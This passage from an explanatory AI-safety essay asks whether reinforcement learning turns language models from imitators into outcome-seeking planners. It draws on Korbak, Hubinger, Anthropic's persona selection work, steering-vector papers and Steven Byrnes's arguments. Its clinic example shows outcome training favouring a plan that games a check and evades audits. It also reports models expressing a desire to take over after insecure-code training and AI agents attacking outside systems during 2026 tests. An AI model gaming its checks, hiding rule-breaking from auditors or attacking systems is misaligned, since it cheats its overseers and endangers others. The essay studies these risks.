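In RLHF, developers often include a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. Let π₀(y) be the pretrained model's probability for an answer y, r(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

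average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the best solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Korbak and colleagues showed that RLHF with this penalty has the form of a Bayesian update, in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward determines how strongly to favor each answer. Hubinger and colleagues cite this result as a reason to think that such training could keep the model a predictor. They suggest making the reward the logarithm of a probability, so that it has a clear meaning as evidence.

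Suppose the clinic's reward is the logarithm of each plan's chance of passing the check. With β = 1, the formula multiplies each plan's probability by that chance, so the uncounted list rises to 6%, as it did after one round of filtering. With β = 1/4, it multiplies by that chance four times, and the list's share rises to 62%. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. The model can therefore be a perfect conditional predictor and still recommend the uncounted list most of the time.

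A commenter on the paper suspected that developers use much weaker penalties than a single update requires, as if the model had seen each training example 50 times. In the clinic, 50 updates would multiply the odds of the uncounted list by 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³.

Real fine-tuned models also depart from the formula. If raters like extra sessions and the phone audit equally, the formula keeps them in their original proportions of 0.60 to 0.38. But models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on just one of several good answers, a pattern called mode collapse. Hubinger and colleagues think mode collapse may be harmless in itself, or even useful, but they take it as a hint that reinforcement learning may change models in other ways.

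### Evidence that post-training selects

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a more recent hypothesis, related to the conditioning hypothesis, in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic and credit the idea to earlier writers, including Hubinger and colleagues.

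Their best evidence comes from surprising side effects of narrow training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The code examples didn't teach this directly, but someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely to be malicious, so the training could plausibly be evidence about the Assistant's character. The side effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it then showed only obedience.

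In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies. Studies of model internals provide similar evidence. A tool that identifies features in a pretrained model usually still works after post-training. Some features for sarcasm or secrecy are active on text about people, and boosting them makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive.

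These results are good evidence that fine-tuning on examples and statements changes which character a model predicts. They are weaker evidence about long training on outcomes, which reinforces whatever works much more strongly, whether or not it fits a character. The announcement of Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals beyond writing plausible text. According to the announcement, developers greatly increased the scale of post-training during 2025, and models with more post-training may become less like characters.

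Experiments with steering vectors test reinforcement learning more directly. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations at some layer, and it is far too small to contain a planner. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only these vectors matched the scores of fully fine-tuned models on standard mathematics tests. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the pretrained network already has, but warns that other tasks might need changes that steering vectors can't make.

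*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors trained by reinforcement learning accounted for a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector in the last layer mostly changed the first token of the answer, favoring words such as "To" and "Step". The vector in the layer before raised the probability of words that describe a process. Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting the model to start a worked solution that it could already continue.

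This is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning had to build these mathematical skills from nothing. But it doesn't favor conditioning over reusing a planner, because in both accounts the machinery exists before reinforcement learning starts. A small vector could select a careful writer, or it could switch on a planner that is then used to increase reward. Some evidence also suggests that post-training adds new structure. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) cites analyses in which fine-tuning created new directions in a model's activations that correspond to reasoning.

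### Byrnes on imitation and reinforcement learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks imitation and reinforcement learning produce competence in quite different ways. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), he describes pretraining as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". If people write "a" in some context, training makes the model write "a" there. By contrast, a person who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. A pretrained model continues the text as people would, without wanting anything.

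Byrnes says that when a current language model produces part of a skilful plan, 99% of the explanation is that people would write it in similar circumstances. He thinks Yudkowsky overlooks this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by picturing human prediction, in which someone forms an expectation and then separately decides what to do.

To support the 99%, Byrnes gives partly invented probabilities that a model will write a correct answer to a hard mathematical problem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, and RLVR about 5.

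But a few bits can decide which plan a model recommends. The four rounds of filtering at the clinic multiplied the odds of the uncounted list by 81, or only about 6 bits. Imitation supplied nearly everything the model needed to write a sensible plan for a clinic, including the idea of an uncounted list, but the outcome check determined which plan it usually wrote. Byrnes himself worries about this stage, because he thinks RLVR selects for success by any means. He thinks RLHF can't prevent this, since raters can't tell a nice AI from one that is nice until it gets a chance to betray people. His evidence that RLVR makes matters worse is modest. He gives a general argument and cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more.

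Byrnes generalizes the contrast in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that an AI can accomplish impressive feats only through imitation of skilled people or through consequentialism, in which it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning (choosing actions by predicting their results) produce consequentialism, which he expects to be ruthless by default.

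Byrnes therefore sees two possible futures for language models. If they keep relying on imitation, they won't get far beyond what people already know, and a different kind of AI will eventually overtake them. If developers find a way to push them far beyond existing knowledge, the models will have to draw on consequentialism. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent new sciences there, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks this method would have to judge ideas by their results, and that after enough centuries its influence would outweigh that of human text.

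### Objections to Byrnes

Several readers doubted that imitation and consequentialism are the only sources of competence. One pointed out that people learn a lot from observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor an obviously dangerous pursuit of goals. Others suggested embedding language models in conventional programs. Byrnes answered that if another general approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. His answer is a reasonable guess about research but not a proof, and the rest of his argument depends on it.

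Another reader asked why a good enough imitation of people wouldn't also imitate the way they invent things. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe learned it. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 students of that subject would learn the subject and the usual mistakes, but it still couldn't create a new field by itself. This is his prediction about how models generalize, and he has no experiment that tests it directly.

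The same reader noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers that trace most abilities to pretraining may soon be out of date. Byrnes distinguished the computing power that developers spend on RLVR from its influence on behavior. He also said what would puzzle him:

- He would definitely be confused if RLVR without any pretraining produced an AI that was not ruthless.
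- He would probably be confused if a model stayed benign after so much RLVR that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognizable language.
- He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the pretrained model would essentially never produce, however cleverly one sampled from it.

Readers also argued that a model that began as an imitator and came to rank consequences might keep humanlike goals. One was moderately optimistic that developers could preserve a good character by continuing to train for it while the model learned from experience. Byrnes doubted that the character would survive unlimited learning, because the model would need some objective to tell good ideas from bad ones, and that objective would eventually dominate.

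According to another reply, trying to break rules unnoticed may earn less reward than following them if chances to cheat are rare and the punishment is large. In the clinic example, this depends on how often the audit catches plans that use the uncounted list. If it catches two-thirds of them, their pass rate falls from 90% to 30%, the same as for other plans, and filtering leaves their share at 2%. If it catches four-fifths, their share falls to about 0.3% after four rounds. But a version of the trick that the audit can't detect still passes 90% of the time, so its odds triple every round. This is an instance of Byrnes's general worry that a reward against lying can't be told apart from a reward against getting caught.

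When Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, interviewed Byrnes in early 2026, he said that coding agents had become very capable, yet they did the task and then waited for the next instruction. He found it easier to see why optimists expect this to continue, though he didn't expect it to last forever. Byrnes agrees that current language models generally seem nice, but his forecast is about systems that get much more of their ability from reinforcement learning.

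### Imitating a system trained on outcomes

Developers often train a model to imitate the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If the stronger model was trained with reinforcement learning, outcomes helped determine the text its imitator learns from, even though nobody scores the imitator on outcomes. Similarly, the chess network in an earlier section learned to look ahead by copying moves that a search had chosen.

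What a new model learns by imitating a goal-trained one should depend on what the training text includes. If the text includes only the final recommendations of the clinic's model after four rounds, the new model would recommend the uncounted list 62% of the time without ever encountering the check, but it might not learn what to recommend after a ban. If the text also includes reasoning in which the older model lists the plans, forecasts the length of the waiting list under each, and picks the plan with the shortest list, the new model could learn to write out all the steps of consequence-ranking and apply them to new plans. The ranking would then take place in its output, where people could read it.

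*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to search in its written reasoning. The researchers trained the model on correct solutions and on examples in which a partly correct solution goes wrong and the model has to back up. They designed the training to avoid encouraging those wrong steps. Each example showed only one step back, but a model that has learned to take one can take several in a row. The researchers used this backtracking to search for solutions without a separate model to score them. The model searches for correct reasoning rather than for effects on the world.

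*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examines what distillation changed inside a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The distilled model sometimes backtracks, stopping to reconsider an earlier step. The researchers found a direction in the original Llama model's activations that increased backtracking when they added it to the distilled model. Adding it to the original model did not cause backtracking.

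So distillation seems to have repurposed an existing representation, as the reuse hypothesis predicts on a larger scale. This also counts against the simplest version of the conditioning hypothesis, in which fine-tuning only amplifies behavior that the pretrained model already had. But the direction explains only part of the backtracking, and reconsidering a step in a mathematical argument is very different from choosing actions by their effects.

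In 2026, AI agents attacked outside computer systems during tests. Developers had trained those agents on prediction and then on whether they completed tasks, so the attacks could have come from either kind of training or from the combination. The attacks are more relevant to Byrnes's concern about selecting for success by any means, but without a comparable agent trained only on prediction, we can't use them to determine what prediction alone produces or how much each stage contributed.
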